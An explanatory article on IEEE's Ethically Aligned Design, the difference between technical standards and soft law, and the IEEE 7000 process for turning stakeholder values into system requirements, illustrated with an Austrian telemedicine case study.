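# IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and the Role of Non-Governmental Technical Standards in AI Governance

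## IEEE, technical standards and soft law

*Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD) is ethical guidance for people who build and run autonomous and intelligent systems (A/IS), a term it uses instead of "AI" to cover both software and robots. Volunteers working under the engineering association IEEE published drafts in 2016 and 2017 and a First Edition in 2019. The same project led to the IEEE 7000 series of formal standards and to a programme that certifies AI systems against ethical criteria. The guidance, standards and certification programme have no legal force of their own.

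IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, dates from 1963, when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers merged with the Institute of Radio Engineers. It is both a professional association and a public charity. IEEE lists standards among its activities, along with journals, conferences, education and awards. On an undated page, it reports more than 533,000 members in over 190 countries, with most members outside the United States.

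The IEEE Standards Association, IEEE's standards arm, publishes the standards behind Wi-Fi (IEEE 802.11) and Ethernet (IEEE 802.3). One company's laptop can connect to another company's router because both companies built to the same standard.

IEEE controls the use of its own name, but it has no regulatory power to inspect companies, demand their records or fine them. In its operations manual, the IEEE Standards Association explains that approval of a standard means both that IEEE believes the document to be consistent with good engineering practice and that the document represents a consensus of the interests it materially affects. A company that puts an IEEE number on a product without authorisation is making its own declaration, and under the manual it must add that IEEE has not certified, endorsed or approved the product. IEEE can authorise groups to certify products on its behalf, but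 companies deal with these groups only if they want a certificate.

In the 2018 wording of the legal notice printed in its standards, IEEE describes their use as "wholly voluntary". This wording appears in ISO/IEEE's *Health informatics* (2019), a standard for communication between medical devices. IEEE also states that it does not independently test or verify the contents of its standards, and that compliance with a standard does not imply compliance with any regulation. It notes that public authorities sometimes cite its standards in laws. In those cases, the legal obligation to comply comes from the authority.

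The Wi-Fi standard hardly needs legal force, because a device that departs from it will not connect. A product that ignores an ethics standard still works just as well, so any pressure on its maker to comply has to come from somewhere else.

### Standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is a published document, agreed through a recognised procedure, that sets requirements or guidance for products, processes or organisations. The formal definition, as given by Croatia's standards body HZN, requires consensus among those who wrote the document and approval by a recognised body. A company's internal rulebook, however detailed, meets neither requirement.

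Lawyers add a third element, which is that compliance is voluntary. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, the European Union's basic law on standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". World trade law makes the same distinction. *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* explains that such a document is a standard if compliance is voluntary and a "technical regulation" if it is mandatory. In everyday usage, the word also covers binding rules. *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), a briefing by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, gives the example of the US federal "standard" for children's car seats, which is binding law. It is more than 18,000 words long and even specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the crash dummy's clothes.

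A standards body is an organisation that develops and publishes standards. Several work on AI, and they differ most in who can become a member.

IEEE's members are individuals, though companies and governments can also take part as organisations in some of its standards projects. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have national members, with one standards body or committee representing each country. At ISO, for example, the American National Standards Institute represents the United States. ISO and IEC have run a joint programme on AI standards since 2017. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency, so its full members are states.

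The main standards bodies in Europe are CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. The preamble to the European Union regulation describes both as based on national representation, in contrast to the telecommunications body ETSI, where companies and other organisations participate directly. CEN and CENELEC also have members from outside the EU, and the British Standards Institution still belongs to both.

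The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the only government body in this group, as it is part of the US Department of Commerce. This section includes it because its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide to finding and managing the risks of an organisation's AI systems, is voluntary.

Not everyone counts IEEE as an international standards body. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that favours market-driven standards, lists IEEE alongside ISO, IEC and ITU as a prominent international body in *AI governance and standards* (2025), but the EU regulation recognises only ISO, IEC and ITU. A text that only IEEE has approved is therefore not an "international standard" in EU law, even if engineers worldwide use it. IEEE texts can, however, become ISO standards. The medical-device standard that carries IEEE's legal notice began as an IEEE text, which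 ISO adopted through a fast-track procedure under an agreement between the two organisations.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study for a Montreal research centre, cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards from IEEE, ISO, ETSI and ITU's telecommunications arm.

### Hard law and soft law

Faveri and colleagues use the term "hard law" for statutes that a legislature passes and for regulations or policies that the executive adopts. The international equivalent is a treaty, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The other international AI instruments that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews, including the OECD's AI principles, are soft law.

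Soft law consists of norms that set expectations of conduct but that no government can directly enforce. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it in similar terms and includes private standards, professional guidelines, codes of conduct, principles and certification programmes. *Soft law 2.0*, by researchers at the centre he directs at Arizona State University, uses nearly the same definition and notes that any organisation can start or amend a soft law programme. *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, by the lawyer Pasqua, groups ISO/IEC standards with the OECD's principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics because none carries a legal penalty.

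The word "directly" matters in that definition because soft law can still be enforced indirectly. Marchant gives two examples from the United States. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that breaks a public promise to follow a code. And in an injury lawsuit, a company's failure to follow a well-known standard could serve as evidence that it did not take reasonable care. In both cases a government body applies existing hard law and uses the soft-law text to establish the facts.

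A reader also cannot tell hard law from soft law by its tone. In a standard, words such as "shall" and "must" mark what a user has to do to claim conformity, and they bind only users who make that claim. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) coded provisions in government documents on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many different uses, and found 94 requirements phrased as "must", most of them outside hard law.

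The same study classed 55 recommendations as enforceable soft law, because they came from bodies with enforcement powers, and 126 as non-enforceable, because they came from bodies without such powers. "Enforceable soft law" stretches the usual definition of soft law, but the distinction is useful because a regulator can follow up its advice with an investigation, while IEEE cannot.

### Process, performance and management-system standards

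Suppose a company builds software that ranks job applicants. Standards could bear on it in three quite different ways.

A process standard specifies the steps a company must take, but not the result its product must reach. The most relevant example here is IEEE 7000, a model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. A company that applies it to software that ranks applicants follows a prescribed series of design steps and keeps records of them. During that process, the company and the people it consults decide how the software should treat different groups of applicants.

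A performance standard specifies the result to be achieved, usually with a measure and a threshold. US employment regulators have long used a rule of thumb of this kind, the four-fifths rule, under which any group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If hiring software shortlists 50 per cent of the men who apply and 35 per cent of the women, the ratio is 0.7 and the software falls short, however carefully it was designed. The nearest equivalent among IEEE's AI standards is IEEE 7001, which describes measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems that an assessor can test a system against.

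A management-system standard applies to the organisation. The leading AI example is ISO/IEC 42001. According to ICC, an organisation that adopts it must show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, document its data well and communicate clearly with partners and customers, and an independent audit can verify that it does. The auditor examines how the company runs itself and doesn't have to test the ranking software on sample applications, so a company with excellent procedures could pass while selling a product that does badly on the four-fifths rule.

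Governments tend to prefer performance measures, where they exist, to prescribed designs, because they leave manufacturers free to choose their own methods. The White House budget office notes in its policy on the use of standards (OMB, 2016) that US trade law directs federal agencies to base their standards on performance criteria when appropriate. This approach is harder to apply to ethics. Few people would dispute how to measure the strength of a car seat's buckle, but they do dispute which of several measures of fairness is right, and setting a threshold imposes one answer. The Ada Lovelace Institute questioned whether an AI standard should even list possible metrics for bias in a dataset, and pointed to a CEN-CENELEC project on trustworthiness that planned to offer only "example metrics". The difficulty of agreeing on measures partly explains why so many AI standards prescribe procedures.

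### Who checks, and what follows from a breach

Conformity assessment checks whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. The maker can do it alone and publish a declaration, or an outside body can do it. If the outside body issues a certificate, the assessment is called certification. A self-declaration is cheap and quick, while a certificate gives the buyer an opinion from someone other than the seller. OMB expresses no general preference between the two and lets each agency choose what suits its needs.

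Trust then depends on the certifier, which is usually a business paid by the company it audits. Accreditation, the response to this problem, is official confirmation that a certifier is competent. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service provides it. ISO and IEC write standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 but do not certify anyone. A certification company audits a firm against the standard, and an accreditation body audits the certification company. Accreditation is not always compulsory, so a certificate can come from a certifier whose competence no one has confirmed.

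These terms make it possible to compare guidelines, standards, certificates and laws on the points where people most often confuse them.

| | Who issues it | Who checks compliance | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guideline** (EAD) | Any organisation that cares to write one | Nobody, as a rule | Criticism at most |
| **Standard** (IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC 42001) | A standards body, by a recognised procedure | The user, or an outside body the user hires | The user cannot truthfully claim conformity; no penalty under the standard itself |
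| **Certificate** (for example, of conformity to ISO/IEC 42001) | A certifying body | The certifying body, through audits | Refusal or loss of the certificate |
| **Law** (the EU's AI Act) | A legislature, or the executive under its authority | Regulators and courts | Fines, orders to change or withdraw a product, or liability to those harmed |

The entries describe each instrument on its own. The consequences of breaching a standard change when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature cites it in a statute, even though its text stays the same. If it is in a contract, for example, a breach of the standard is also a breach of contract.

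EAD and the IEEE 7000 series come from one project but fall in different rows of the table. Two months before the First Edition appeared, Marchant wrote that the project had two outputs, a guide and a set of standards, and that the standards were "even more relevant" to governance. He listed fourteen of them, from P7000 on ethical concerns in system design to P7013 on automated facial analysis. The "P" stands for project, and IEEE drops it when it approves a standard. Each standard had its own working group and had to pass through IEEE's formal consensus procedure.

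The initiative that wrote EAD belonged to Industry Connections, an IEEE programme for collaborative work outside formal standards-making, so EAD did not go through that procedure. In its template notice for Industry Connections publications, the IEEE Standards Association states that the document is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". The published documents of the IEEE 7000 series are standards, so a company can claim to conform to IEEE 7000, and an assessor can check its records and find the claim false. EAD is a guideline, and an assessor cannot pass or fail a company on its recommendations.

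## What Ethically Aligned Design says and how it was written

IEEE launched the Global Initiative, the volunteer programme that wrote EAD, in April 2016. In a background note, IEEE describes the initiative's purpose as moving beyond "the paranoia and the uncritical admiration" that surrounded intelligent machines. The volunteers split into committees, and each committee wrote the section on its subject.

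### From the 2016 draft to the First Edition

IEEE published the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016 as a request for comments. More than a hundred people from universities, companies and governments had worked on the draft, which took eight months. A co-chair of the committee on general principles recalled on Robohub, a robotics news site, "a very demanding timetable" of meetings, mostly by phone, with one gathering in The Hague at the end of August. The draft's eight sections covered general principles, embedding values in machines, design methods, artificial general intelligence, personal data, autonomous weapons, economics and law. IEEE called the recommendations "candidates" because the committees were still debating them.

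The public had until 6 March 2017 to respond, and sent more than 200 pages of comments. These included Privacy International's *Submission to the IEEE Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence*. The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017) followed in May with comments from workshop participants.

The organisers had meant to deal with every comment directly, but there were too many. IEEE's *Executive Summary* of the second draft highlights two frequent complaints. One was that the committees used key terms inconsistently, so a new committee began work on a glossary. The other was that the first draft was "fairly 'Western'" in outlook. The organisers agreed, since most of the first hundred members came from North America and the European Union. They recruited members from countries including China, Japan, South Korea,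 Brazil, Mexico, Russia, Iran and Thailand, and added a committee on classical ethics. Its chapter in the First Edition discusses Buddhist, Confucian, Shinto and African Ubuntu traditions as well as European philosophy.

Robotics Law Journal (2018) reported that the legal status of AI, which the first draft had not considered, also moved to the front of the law section, partly because of feedback.

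The second draft appeared in December 2017, by which time the Global Initiative had grown to more than 250 people. It added five sections, on classical ethics, well-being, policy, mixed reality and affective computing (systems that detect or simulate emotion), and replaced the first draft's "AI/AS" with "A/IS". The organisers received more than 300 pages of comments and posted them unedited in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*. The contributors included Intel and two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and ARTICLE 19. But 16 of the roughly 70 entries in the contributor list are groups from the University of Virginia, mostly engineering students, so the consultation reached less widely than the page count suggests.

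Some commenters doubted the whole approach. Karen Rivoire, who had spent 27 years in marketing and human resources, thought that one page of questions would change behaviour more effectively than a full report. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester at Thomson Reuters, listed industries in which self-regulation had failed and asked IEEE to recommend independent checks. The First Edition partly meets Nippoldt's request. In an endnote, it calls for competent agencies to certify A/IS, with public authorities taking part or in control.

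The organisers had planned for the committees to vote on each candidate recommendation for the final text. The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, dropped the word "candidate" on the grounds that a "vetting process" had taken place. IEEE's account of that process doesn't mention a vote. It says the reviewers considered whether each chapter was mature, whether the chapters agreed with one another and with IEEE's policy statements, and whether IEEE could stay neutral in areas where it might later become active.

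The Board of Governors of the IEEE Standards Association credited more than a thousand experts with developing the First Edition and endorsed it for "consideration and guidance", without adopting each recommendation as IEEE policy. According to its disclaimer, the authors speak for themselves, and their views may differ from the official positions of IEEE and of their employers. Individual contributors may not agree with everything in the text either. Quoting a line of EAD as "IEEE's position" is therefore an overstatement. In the 2017 draft, IEEE also stated that the document should not be treated as a code of conduct for engineers, who already have such codes.

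### Three pillars, eight principles and the chapters

The First Edition is 291 pages long. It opens with three "pillars", which are broad aims:

- **Universal human values.** A/IS should respect human rights, increase well-being and protect the environment, and should serve everyone, not just one company or country.
- **Political self-determination and data agency.** A/IS can support political freedom when people control the data that represents them.
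- **Technical dependability.** A/IS should reliably do what their designers intended, and people should be able to monitor and audit them.

Ethically Aligned Design turns these aims into requirements through eight general principles. Most apply to "creators", who design and manufacture systems, or to "operators", who have expertise in using them.

| Principle | Who has to act | What the principle requires | Earlier drafts |
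|---|---|---|---|
| **Human rights** | Not named | Systems respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights | 2016 (as "human benefit") and 2017 |
| **Well-being** | Creators | Increased human well-being is a primary criterion of success | 2017 |
| **Data agency** | Creators | People can access and securely share their data and keep control of their identity | None |
| **Effectiveness** | Creators and operators | Evidence that the system works and suits its purpose | None |
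| **Transparency** | Not named | It is always possible to discover the basis of a decision | 2016 and 2017 |
| **Accountability** | Not named | The system provides an unambiguous rationale for its decisions | 2016 (as "responsibility") and 2017 |
| **Awareness of misuse** | Creators | Protection against all potential misuses and risks | 2016 (as "education and awareness") and 2017 |
| **Competence** | Creators and operators | Creators specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation needs, and operators meet that specification | None |

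In 2016 the committee introduced each principle with a question, such as how to ensure that AI does not infringe human rights. By 2019 seven of the eight principles used "shall", the word that marks a requirement in a standard. In EAD the word only adds emphasis, because no one can claim conformity with the document.

The recommendations under each principle are usually more modest than the principle itself. It is impossible for creators to "guard against all potential misuses", as one principle requires, but the recommendation is to learn how people might misuse a system and design it to minimise the opportunity. A recommendation can also address different parties than its principle does. The data agency principle is addressed to creators, while its recommendation calls on organisations in general, including governments. Ethically Aligned Design argues that consent to data use has become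 meaningless because people click through terms they cannot realistically read. It proposes giving each person a software agent that evaluates requests for personal data and grants limited permissions on their behalf. A hospital patient's agent, for example, might allow a scan to be used for diagnosis but not for advertising.

Under its human rights principle, *Ethically Aligned Design* recommends that A/IS always be subordinate to human judgment and control and that, for the foreseeable future, they not be granted rights equal to human rights.

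The committee argues that a product can be legal, profitable and safe and still reduce people's well-being. It therefore wants creators to use established measures of well-being, such as those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, alongside profit and productivity. The principle makes well-being "a" primary criterion, which leaves room for others. The introduction to the principles is stricter and places benefits to people and the natural environment above commercial considerations. A company that had to choose between profit and its users' well-being could find support for different decisions in the two passages.

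After the principles come nine chapters, on classical ethics, well-being, affective computing, personal data, design methods, sustainable development, embedding values, policy, and law. They range from 13 pages on policy to 71 on law. Each sets out "issues" and gives recommendations for dealing with them. One issue in both earlier drafts, for example, was that poor documentation hinders ethical design. The First Edition suggests that readers pick out the principles and chapters relevant to their product and work through the recommendations, as "a simple form of impact assessment". Readers choose which issues to consider, so two companies with similar products could choose different ones and both say that they had used EAD.

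### A diagnostic tool from design to decommissioning

The general principles cover the design, development, deployment, adoption and decommissioning of a system. Suppose, for example, a company makes software that examines chest scans for signs of lung cancer, and a hospital buys it.

At the design stage, the company decides what counts as success. Under the well-being principle, it would have to consider both the number of cancers the software finds and harms such as the anxiety and unnecessary biopsies that false alarms cause. Under the competence principle, it would specify who can use the tool safely, since a radiologist and a general practitioner need different amounts of help to interpret the same result.

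Under the accountability recommendations, the company should register the tool's main features during development. These include its intended use, training data, algorithms and loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). The effectiveness recommendations call for meaningful measures of performance that allow for sampling error. If the tool finds 90 of the 100 cancers in a test set, its detection rate in similar patients could plausibly be from about 83 to 94 per cent. The company should explain that range to the hospital and make the results available to regulators and safety certifiers.

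At deployment, the hospital, as the operator, should write a policy that covers who may use the tool, what training they need, how well the tool should perform and when staff should override it. The company should build in safeguards against incompetent use, such as warnings or restricted functions for beginners. It should also explain to patients, in terms they can understand, the operator's role and the possible consequences of an operator's mistake.

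The committee warns that as automated decisions come to seem normal, operators become less likely, and perhaps less able, to question them. A radiologist who has seen the tool get hundreds of scans right may stop looking hard at the next one. The committee also recommends designs that let creators combine measurements from many deployments. Pooled results from several hospitals might show that the tool performs badly with one make of scanner, a problem that a hospital with only that make could easily miss.

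EAD offers the least guidance on decommissioning. The introduction to the principles lists this stage, but none of the recommendations under the eight principles deals with retiring a system, so the hospital would have to work out its duties from more general passages. Patients would presumably keep their claims to data the tool had stored. The accountability recommendations call for it to be "always possible" to find out who is legally responsible, so the hospital would also have to keep the registration record after retiring the tool, in case a patient discovers a missed tumour years later.

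### "Always discoverable" and "unambiguous"

The transparency principle states that "the basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable." It is the only one of the eight principles that uses "should" instead of "shall", but "always" allows no exceptions. In the 2016 draft, the committee wrote that it must always be possible to discover the root cause if a system caused harm, while the 2019 wording covers every decision.

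If "basis" means the inputs and calculations that led to a decision, almost any software could comply as long as someone kept complete logs. But the committee defines a system as transparent only if someone can find out "how and why" it reached a given decision, and the reason may not be clear from logs alone.

The accountability principle is harder to meet than the transparency principle because it requires the system to give an unambiguous reason for its decisions, whereas transparency requires only that someone can find the basis of a decision. The First Edition is inconsistent about whether the accountability requirement covers every decision. Its summaries of the principles refer to "all decisions made", while the heading of the accountability section has only "decisions made".

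Large neural networks do not easily satisfy either principle. Such a network turns a scan into a score through millions or billions of arithmetic operations, using numbers set during training. Engineers can record and repeat every operation to trace how the network reached its score, but no single operation corresponds to a reason such as "the nodule has an irregular edge". Researchers can estimate which parts of an image mattered most, but two methods can highlight different areas of the same scan. A language model can give a reason for its answer, but that reason may not match the process that produced the answer.

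Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, raised this problem in comments on the second draft. He pointed out that an algorithm can be completely open to inspection and still be unintelligible to people, as deep neural networks already were to some extent. He argued that people use AI precisely for problems too complex for humans, and that the solutions may be just as hard to understand. He asked what guidance IEEE had for such systems already in use. In his view, if the people affected know about the limitation and take part in the decision, the matter is more a trade-off between risk and benefit than an ethical issue.

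In the First Edition's discussion of transparency, IEEE accepts that some tasks "may defy simple explanation", a caution missing from the 2016 version of the principle. Under competence, it accepts that machine learning might not leave a clear record of the steps that led a system to its current state. The wording of the two principles makes no allowance for either difficulty.

EAD's best defence is its recommendation on transparency, which calls for standards with "measurable, testable levels" of transparency and accepts that different people need different kinds. The user of a care robot might have a button that makes the robot explain its last action. A certification agency might need to see the algorithms and how their makers verified them, and an accident investigator might need a recorder like an aircraft's. A neural network can meet at least some of these requirements. The tool that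 reads lung scans could store each scan, the software version and the score, so that an investigator could reconstruct what happened.

One could defend the accountability principle in a similar way, by looking for the rationale in the whole arrangement of people and software. The hospital could explain that it called a patient back because the tool's score exceeded a threshold the hospital had set after a trial. That explanation gives a clear reason for the action and identifies who chose the threshold. It also fits the principle's stated purpose, which is to make it possible to apportion blame among creators and operators. Hospitals hold radiologists responsible for their judgments even though radiologists cannot always explain why a shadow looks malignant.

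The defence works better for transparency than for accountability. Engineers can build and test levels of transparency, which became the basis of a separate IEEE standard. The threshold explains why the hospital acted on the score, but not why this patient's scan received it, which the patient may well want to know. Read literally, the accountability principle would rule out most large neural networks. Some people might welcome that in medicine or criminal justice, but it would be strange in guidance for all A/IS, including chatbots. The principle makes more sense as an aim, and the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* describes its recommendations as partly "aspirational".

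### The chapters left out

The First Edition omits three committees' chapters, which covered autonomous weapons, extended reality (the new name for mixed reality), and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks. IEEE left them out "for timing reasons". That is plausible for a rushed project, although the weapons and AGI committees were among the original eight and had published sections in both drafts.

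The AGI committee warned in 2016 that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that adding safety to advanced systems later may be difficult. IEEE was more guarded in the second draft, whose summary referred to "alleged" AGI and attributed the warning about dangerous behaviour to "some theories". The summary still stated that some AGI-level designs likely could not be aligned with human interests, and it advised developers to find out how different designs would perform as they became more capable.

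The weapons committee had listed eleven issues in 2016, including rapid escalation of conflicts, weapons that an attacker could use without being identified, and the lack of standards for verifying a weapon's design. It wanted humans to keep meaningful control over weapons, with audit trails to show who was accountable. The mixed reality committee was concerned with people's control over their own identity once devices could personalise what each person saw.

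Omitting these chapters narrowed EAD considerably. The First Edition's general principles apply to all A/IS, including weapons and AGI in theory, but it has no chapter to guide engineers who work on either. IEEE gave no date for the missing chapters and said only that, after review and acceptance, they could appear in EAD or other IEEE publications.

### The Global Initiative 2.0

In 2023 the programme's executive committee agreed on a new phase, the Global Initiative 2.0. IEEE describes the phase's central idea as a "Safety First Principle", under which developers build safety into a system from the outset rather than only reduce risks. A company following this principle would look for patients for whom the lung-scan tool works badly during design and change the tool before selling it, instead of releasing it with a warning about those patients.

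This is a change of emphasis from EAD, whose subtitle gives priority to human well-being. Vlad had complained in his comments on the second draft that the page on misuse barely mentioned safety, although people can misuse a system by accident as well as on purpose. On the new programme's group page, IEEE argues that safety is well established in reliability engineering but that people often misunderstand it when they apply it to systems that combine technology with people and institutions. With the lung-scan tool, patients could come to harm because tired radiologists trusted it too much, even if the software never malfunctioned.

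The programme's members are exploring a new family of standards for generative AI and large language models, developing toolkits for industries and governments, and forming a community of "AI Safety Champions" to share good practice. They also plan a campaign to make the IEEE 7000 series better known. None of these four areas of work is specifically about AGI, autonomous weapons or extended reality.

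IEEE renewed the programme in 2026. It remains an Industry Connections activity, as it was when it produced EAD, so its members can propose standards for generative AI but cannot approve them. The main publication IEEE has announced for the new phase is a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance". The programme's page still lists the report as future work and shows no finished publications from this phase.

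## IEEE 7000: turning ethical values into system requirements

IEEE 7000 is a process standard for organisations that want to consider ethical values while they design a product or service. IEEE published it in September 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted it a year later as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Whereas EAD gives readers eight principles to start from, IEEE 7000 has no fixed list of values, though an annex lists typical ones for reference. A company that follows the standard has to find out which values its product affects, rank them, and turn them into requirements that engineers can implement and test.

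Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna and vice-chair of the working group, wrote the first draft in 2017, starting from her textbook. In *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022), she explains that the group called a system "ethical" if it is compatible with the values of the communities in which people use it. The standard covers all kinds of systems, including AI, but gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy (ISO/IEC/IEEE 2022, scope).

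Spiekermann calls the underlying method value-based engineering. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) sets it out in 14 requirements and 20 recommendations, which are the authors' own and not clauses of the standard. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes how the method works under the published standard.

Four of the standard's five processes lead from an idea to a design, and the fifth, transparency management, runs alongside them. A specialist called the Value Lead guides the team through the work. This person needs to know moral philosophy, the law on matters such as privacy, and enough engineering to talk to developers, which is a rare combination. Managers, engineers and product managers all have to take part, so the Value Lead is explicitly not "the person in charge of ethics".

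The standard's demands on the organisation itself are less clear. Citing the standard's introduction, Spiekermann and Winkler list five conditions that "must also be met", including enough time and money for the work and commitment from senior management. But the introduction to the joint edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), describes these conditions only as policies that make the standard easier to apply, and states that the introduction is not part of the standard. A company that gave the team little time would find the process hard, but would not fail to conform for that reason alone.

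### Exploring the context

The best-documented trial of the early steps involved an Austrian telemedicine start-up. *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) applied a draft of the standard to the company's business plan. Patients would fill in an online questionnaire, talk to one of the company's doctors by video, and receive a prescription, a sick note or a referral. The selling point was a database of specialists whom other doctors had recommended.

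The first process starts from a rough idea of this kind. The project team and the Value Lead turn it into a concept of operations, which outlines the system's parts, its data flows and who is responsible for each. They also describe the system's intended setting and list its stakeholders. Direct stakeholders use or buy the system, and in this case they included patients and the company's own doctors. Indirect stakeholders, such as good specialists whom nobody had recommended, are affected by the system without using it.

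Some harms appear only when a product succeeds, so the researchers assumed that the start-up's product would. They supposed that its referrals would make up 30 to 40 per cent of the recommended specialists' business, and that more than a tenth of patients would not speak German well enough for a consultation. They also assessed how much control the start-up had over its suppliers. It could audit its data storage provider, but video-chat providers offered only off-the-shelf contracts, so the start-up could promise patients confidential consultations without being able to verify that they were confidential.

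This step depends on guesses about the future, and some teams have little information to base them on. A company that develops general image-recognition software may not know whether a customer will use it to find tumours or to aim drones. Spiekermann and Winkler advise such companies to begin the analysis no later than when someone trains or applies the system for a known industry. They also recommend revisiting the context description after launch.

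### Eliciting values with three moral theories

The second process begins with the concept of operations and the list of stakeholders. Representatives of the stakeholders, together with the project team, answer three questions, each drawn from a different moral theory:

- **Consequences (utilitarianism).** What good and bad effects would the system have if many people used it?
- **Character (virtue ethics).** What would widespread use do, over the years, to the character of the people affected?
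- **Duties (duty ethics).** Which of the values at stake are so important to the participants personally that they want society to preserve them?

All three theories come from Western philosophy. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that ideas of virtue and duty exist in most cultures, and the standard encourages a fourth question based on the ethical or spiritual tradition of the place where the system will be used.

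The standard uses several ethical theories because people who are asked only about benefits and harms tend to consider only consequences. In the telemedicine case, the question about consequences produced the most ideas, but the question about character produced the most original ones. Participants suggested that doctors who rated one another could become competitive, greedy or dishonest, and that patients used to instant consultations could lose the ability to wait. Neither problem was in the business plan, which listed 12 values such as efficiency, convenience and privacy.

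The Value Lead then sorts the answers into core values and value qualities. A core value is one that stakeholders treat as central, usually because they want it for its own sake. A value quality is a more specific feature that supports or undermines a core value. Patients who wanted to control their health data, keep it secure or stay anonymous were describing qualities of privacy. The researchers reduced the participants' answers to 93 distinct values and then to 14 clusters, each built around one core value. Next, the Value Lead does a conceptual analysis to add qualities that the participants missed. For privacy, several come from EU data protection law, including people's right to take their data to another provider.

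The result can only be as good as the choice of participants. Here, eighteen pairs of master's students imagined what patients and outside doctors would think, but no real ones took part. The result also depends on the person who sorts the answers. Spiekermann and Winkler counted 467 positive and negative effects in their 2020 paper, and 54 distinct harms and 63 distinct benefits in 2022, so there is no single count of the values found, even for one case. They warn that the most frequently mentioned values can overshadow more important ones. Lists of principles can also steer participants. In one exercise, students who had read such a list put privacy first, while others who talked to elderly shoppers put helpfulness first.

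### Ranking the values

The company's leaders and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters using the standard's seven criteria. Stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm. The organisation should not use people merely as a means to an end, and it should preserve the environment as far as possible. Leaders should be able to take personal responsibility for the ranking and commit to it in the company's business mission. The organisation should also respect its own stated principles and consider existing ethical guidelines, which could include EAD.

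The start-up's chief executive rearranged the 14 clusters on a table until they formed a coherent plan. The researchers advised putting knowledge first, which would have turned the service into a network where doctors helped one another with difficult cases. The chief executive put equality first, believing that everyone should have access to a good specialist, and placed efficiency, empathy and fairness at the bottom. The two rankings would have led to different products, since a network of doctors needs to store and share a lot of patient data, while a referral service can keep very little.

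To rank values, Spiekermann and Winkler follow the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that some values are objectively higher than others, for example because they last longer or because people want them for their own sake. On this view, doctors' respect for their colleagues ranks above the efficiency of a database, since efficiency is a means to something else. But for a patient, efficiency may mean seeing a specialist sooner. The choice is then between doctors' respect for one another and patients' health, and Scheler's hierarchy gives much less obvious guidance.

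The main output is a ranked set of value clusters. Spiekermann and Winkler also recommend a public statement of the company's "value mission", signed by its leaders. They think the team should sometimes conclude that the company ought not to build the product. Commercial pressure is strongest at this point, because the people who approve the ranking usually want the product to go ahead.

### From values to requirements and controls

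In the third process, the team uses the ranked clusters to write ethical value requirements for each value quality. These are requirements on the organisation or system that serve the values identified by the stakeholders and the conceptual analysis. For example, "informed consent" is a quality of the core value of privacy, and a requirement for it could be that patients can instantly find an explanation, understandable to laypeople, of how the company uses their data. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend adding a minimum threshold wherever possible. Without one, a company could post a long legal notice and declare the requirement met.

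The team records everything in a Value Register, which links each core value to its qualities, each quality to its requirements, and each requirement to features of the design. Numbered entries make these links traceable in both directions. A manager can look up "equality" and check whether any feature supports it, and an engineer who wants to remove a feature can find out which value it protects. A missing link is easy to spot because it leaves a value with no requirement or a requirement with no feature. Companies have long been able to endorse ethical principles sincerely while their developers work from a separate list of product features, and the register is also meant to prevent this.

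Some requirements need no software. If the telemedicine company promises poor patients access to specialists, it has to find specialists who will treat them at an affordable price. For the rest, engineers use the fourth process, ethical risk-based design, to identify what could stop the system from meeting each requirement and choose a control for each threat. In its launch statement on Business Wire, IEEE presented this as a broader view of risk than traditional assessments, which often concentrate on physical harm.

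Where the stakes are high, as with health data, the team also assesses how much damage a failure would do and how likely each threat is, chooses stronger controls for greater risks, and documents the risk that remains. Security engineers have long worked this way and can often estimate how likely an attack is. But nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance that doctors will lose respect for one another, and Spiekermann and Winkler accept a simple judgment about whether such a threat is realistic. Ready-made components are another weak point, since a small company may have neither the access nor the expertise to examine them.

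Transparency management, the fifth process, draws on the records of the other four. Spiekermann and Winkler say the Value Register should show who took part, where they disagreed, which executives endorsed the priorities and which engineers accepted each level of risk. They cite Volkswagen, where it took months to establish who had decided to install software that misstated cars' emissions. They argue that if nobody is willing to sign for a decision, the team should reconsider it. But the records take time to keep, and a team that fills them in afterwards to satisfy an auditor gets little of the benefit.

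### A worked example

The telemedicine study stopped before detailed design, so the continuation below is illustrative. The four values and most of the threats come from the published case. The thresholds and tests are invented to show what a completed register could contain.

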